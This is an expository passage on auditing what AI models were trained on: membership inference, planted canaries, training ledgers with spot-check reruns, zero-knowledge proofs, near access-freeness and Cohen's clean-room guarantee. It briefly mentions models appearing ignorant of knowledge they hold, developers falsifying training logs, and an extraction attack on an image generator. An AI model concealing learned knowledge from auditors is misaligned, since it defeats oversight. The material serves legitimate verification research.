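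A positive result can mislead too. If one in 500 of the suspected documents had been in the training data, more than 99 in 100 of those flagged at the 3.8% rate would be false positives.

The test works much better on collections of documents. With 13 matched pairs, it had an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on that kind of document set. But the unseen documents used for comparison must be of the same kind. When the researchers compared 13 unseen scientific papers with posts from a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data over 99.9% of the time. Training on other papers had made the model better at predicting all scientific papers, and this effect was larger than the extra gain from training on a particular one.

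Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests for whether an item was in a model's training data often flag items that only closely resemble the training data. They imagined a trial in which a developer accused of using private data discredits the investigator by pointing this out. The flaw matters less to someone checking for hazardous knowledge, because a text that closely resembles a dangerous paper may be dangerous too.

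### Can membership inference serve as proof?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that these attacks, which test whether a text was in a model's training data, can't prove that a developer used it. An accuser would have to show how rarely the test would wrongly flag a model trained without the text. That would mean training such models, and nobody outside the company has the data or the money.

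Accusers have tried to get around this by comparing the text with others written after the model's cutoff, but newer texts differ in subject and style. Banaei and colleagues cite work in which simple programs distinguished the older texts from the newer ones better than the published tests did, without using the model. Comparing a published article with its unpublished drafts doesn't work either, because other people may have quoted or discussed the published version, and the model may have been trained on what they wrote.

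Zhang and colleagues suggest planting something random instead. A news site could add a random nine-digit number to each article. The accuser would later rank all billion possible numbers by how well the model predicts them after the article. If the model had never trained on the planted number, that number would have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of ranking first. Rural used the same idea when it put invented subscribers in its telephone directory. Owners can also put a statistical watermark in their text, or try to get the model to reproduce a long passage.

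These methods can prove that a text was in the data, but they can't confirm a developer's claim that it wasn't. The real number might rank poorly because the model was trained on it only once and retained no trace, or because someone removed it before reposting the article.

Cryptography doesn't solve this problem. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) describes how a company could use one to prove the outcome of a membership test called Min-K% while keeping its model secret. But in the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, Min-K% scored 0.527, barely better than guessing. The proof would guarantee that the company had run the test honestly, but the result would still be very weak evidence of whether the model had trained on a given text.

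### Questioning the model

A model that doesn't answer a question may lack the knowledge, may have learned to refuse, or may answer only when asked a better question, as talkie did about the Second World War.

Researchers can avoid refusals by measuring how probable a model rates a true statement instead of asking it a question. Luo and colleagues did this alongside their recall test. The historical models assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoffs than to earlier ones, while Llama 3.1, a modern model, rated both about equally probable. As with talkie's earlier test, this average supports the cutoffs in general but can't show that a model never learned about a particular event. Probabilities can also make a model seem more ignorant than it is, as they did for Glarou and Jaggi's models after RMU. The relearning test is designed to detect this.

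As the calculation for talkie showed, a score of zero sets a useful upper limit only if the tester knows how often the model recalls what it did learn. A developer could measure this by planting harmless invented facts in the training data, some once and some many times, and testing how many the model recalls. If the model can't recall an invented fact that appeared eight times in its training data, its failure to answer questions about pathogens is little evidence that it never learned the answers.

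Correct answers are also hard to interpret, because they don't show where the model got them. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned a model on reworded versions of half the puzzles in a reasoning test. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the other half. A tester with only the scores could not have told which half had been reworded for training.

### Keeping a record of training

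A developer could instead record everything the model reads, as Blanchard's logs did for the files Claude opened while rewriting chardet. But outsiders need some assurance that the developer didn't make up the record afterwards, so the developer can publish a *hash* before training. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing even one letter of the file would change the hash, so publishing it commits the developer to a particular set of documents.

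A commitment doesn't prove that the developer trained on those documents and no others. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a ledger that lists the documents used at each step and records a fingerprint of the weights, but the paper acknowledges that the ledger doesn't verify that training ran as recorded. A dishonest developer could log the clean data and train on something else.

Checking this means repeating some of the training. In *OVIG* (2026), the developer commits to saved states of the model, and auditors then rerun randomly chosen stretches of training between them. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) similarly uses a secure processor to recheck randomly chosen steps while training continues. If auditors reran a random 1% of steps, a developer who cheated on 300 steps would have about a 5% chance of escaping detection, but one who slipped a single document into a single step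 would have a 99% chance.

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe what they call the first practical system of this kind for models with billions of weights. At each training step, the system fingerprints the data, and the model before and after the update. It then signs the fingerprints and adds them to a chain in which any later change would show. It also reruns about 1% of the steps. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, it detected undeclared or missing data almost every time the amount was large enough to matter. On the largest model, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

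An outsider who has only the finished model and the certificate can check that a particular test question was not in the training data, but would need the data itself to confirm what it did contain. The fingerprints match only exact fragments, so the certificate can support a claim that a page was absent but can't rule out a paraphrase of it.

The system also has to start from a known state, because if training starts from an older model, the new certificate can't show what that model was trained on. Liu and Sharma assume the developer can't tamper with the program that signs the records, although it runs on the developer's own machines. They try to ensure this by disguising the program's code.

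Zero-knowledge proofs could remove some of this need for trust. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), the developer commits to a dataset and then proves that each batch came from it and that each update followed the rules. But the method covers only fine-tuning of a small set of added weights. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving a whole training run is much harder than proving that a model gave a certain answer. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs up to a second per step for a network with 10 million weights, and consider such methods too slow to be practical.

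The survey also describes ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to the data and the model and proves that the model was trained on that data. Auditors can then request calculations on the data without seeing it. These could in principle include a search for a forbidden passage.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) calls itself a proof of training, but the statement it defines is about a number calculated from the model's weights and a list of test passages. That statement does not include the training documents, so proving it would not show what the model was trained on.

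*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a data centre trusted by both sides could receive the full record of a training run and rerun parts of it. The data centre would hold the documents as well as their fingerprints, so it could also look for paraphrases. But the developer would have to hand over its most closely guarded data.

### Near access-freeness

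Even a perfect record doesn't show whether an answer depended on a particular page. The direct way to find out is to train a second model without the page and compare the two, but nobody can afford to do that for every document. Some researchers have tried to design training methods with a mathematical guarantee instead.

Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak proposed the first such guarantee for copyright, *near access-freeness*, in 2023. It compares the real model with a "safe" model trained without a given work. For any prompt, the real model may be at most 2*ᵏ* times as likely as the safe one to give any particular answer. If *k* is 3 and the safe model has a one in a billion chance of reproducing a poem, the real model's chance is at most eight in a billion.

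Their main method splits the training data in half and trains a model on each half. For every possible answer, it takes the lower of the two models' probabilities, then scales the results up so they add to one. If a poem is in only one half, the model trained on the other half should give it a very low probability, which keeps the combined probability low.

Cohen proved that the combined model can still reproduce an entire work. Suppose the training method stores each work under a summary of its ideas, and a user prompts the combined model with the summary of a children's book from the first half of the data. The first model returns the book with certainty, so it gives every other answer a probability of zero. The second model gives the book a tiny but nonzero probability. Taking the lower probability for each answer leaves zero for everything except the book, and rescaling the probabilities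 to sum to one makes the book certain. The user gets the full text without having known any of it. The definition allows this because *k* can differ from prompt to prompt, and it is enormous for this one.

Fixing *k* at a small value doesn't solve the problem. A model's answers could encode its training data in slight biases, like coins that each land heads a little too often or too rarely. Each answer would look almost random, but a user who asked enough questions could reconstruct the whole dataset.

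Cohen designed these models to fail, and accepts that near access-freeness may still be useful in many ordinary settings. But Cohen also describes some practical evidence of the problem. Li, Shen and Kawaguchi attacked an image generator by repeating a prompt and keeping the picture closest to a copyrighted one. This raised the rate of infringing pictures from 0.40% to 13.64% when the prompt was the copyrighted picture's original caption, and from 8.52% to 77.36% when they used specially written prompts. The test isn't conclusive, because their version of the protection differed from the published one.

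### Cohen's guarantee, with numbers

Cohen's alternative, the clean-room guarantee, covers everything a user does with a model, including asking many questions. If a user's risk of copying a work is at most β in the clean room, where the model was trained without that work, then their risk with the real model is at most κ.

Cohen proves that one existing technique, *differential privacy*, can provide this. It adds random noise during training so that no single document has much influence. Adding or removing one document can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most *e*^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. (The full definition also allows a small extra error, which the figures below set to zero.)

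A user with a risk of at most β of copying a particular novel in the clean room therefore has a risk of at most *e*^ε × β with the real model. The user might copy any of the *N* copyrighted works represented in the data, so the proof adds up those risks. It then adds β for works that were never in the data:

κ = (*e*^ε × *N* + 1) × β

With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, the multiplier is about 30 million. Someone writing a wedding toast might accept a one in ten risk of copying, which requires a β of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. A famous novelist who wants a risk of one in a billion would need a β of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. (Cohen's own example gives roughly 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵, which don't fit the formula.)

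Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve a β of one in a million or one in a billion. At one in a billion, the formula limits the risk to about 3%. At one in a million, the limit is about 30, which is meaningless because a probability can't exceed 1. Cohen thinks the formula is too pessimistic, since a user writing about birds is unlikely to copy *The Cat in the Hat*. But neither the user nor anyone else can check the user's β.

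The proof also requires what Cohen calls a *golden* dataset, in which at most one document derives from any copyrighted work. If ten documents quote the same novel, removing the novel's influence means removing all ten, and the multiplier for that novel rises from *e*⁵, or about 148, to *e*⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. Cohen thinks people could assemble a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items, at considerable expense, which might be enough to fine-tune a model.

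This condition makes the guarantee a poor fit for hazardous knowledge. Differential privacy limits how much a model learns from any one document, but the model can still learn what many documents share. If a hundred papers describe the same dangerous method, a model could learn it without depending much on any one of them.

### The legal objection

Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann object that near access-freeness misunderstands copyright law. Its supporters want a defendant to be able to argue that a model without access to the work would have been almost as likely to produce the same thing. But in a passage Cohen quotes, the three say that someone who copied a work can't escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Independent creation is a defence only for people who actually created the work independently, and prosecutors'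 evidence must meet a similar standard under *Kastigar*.

Cohen agrees with the objection and doesn't present the clean-room guarantee as a legal defence. The guarantee is meant to make copying unlikely. When copying happens anyway, Cohen proposes that the model's provider should pay if the copied work appears too often in the training data. Experts for both sides could examine the data and testify, and they would have to look for reworded copies as well as exact ones.
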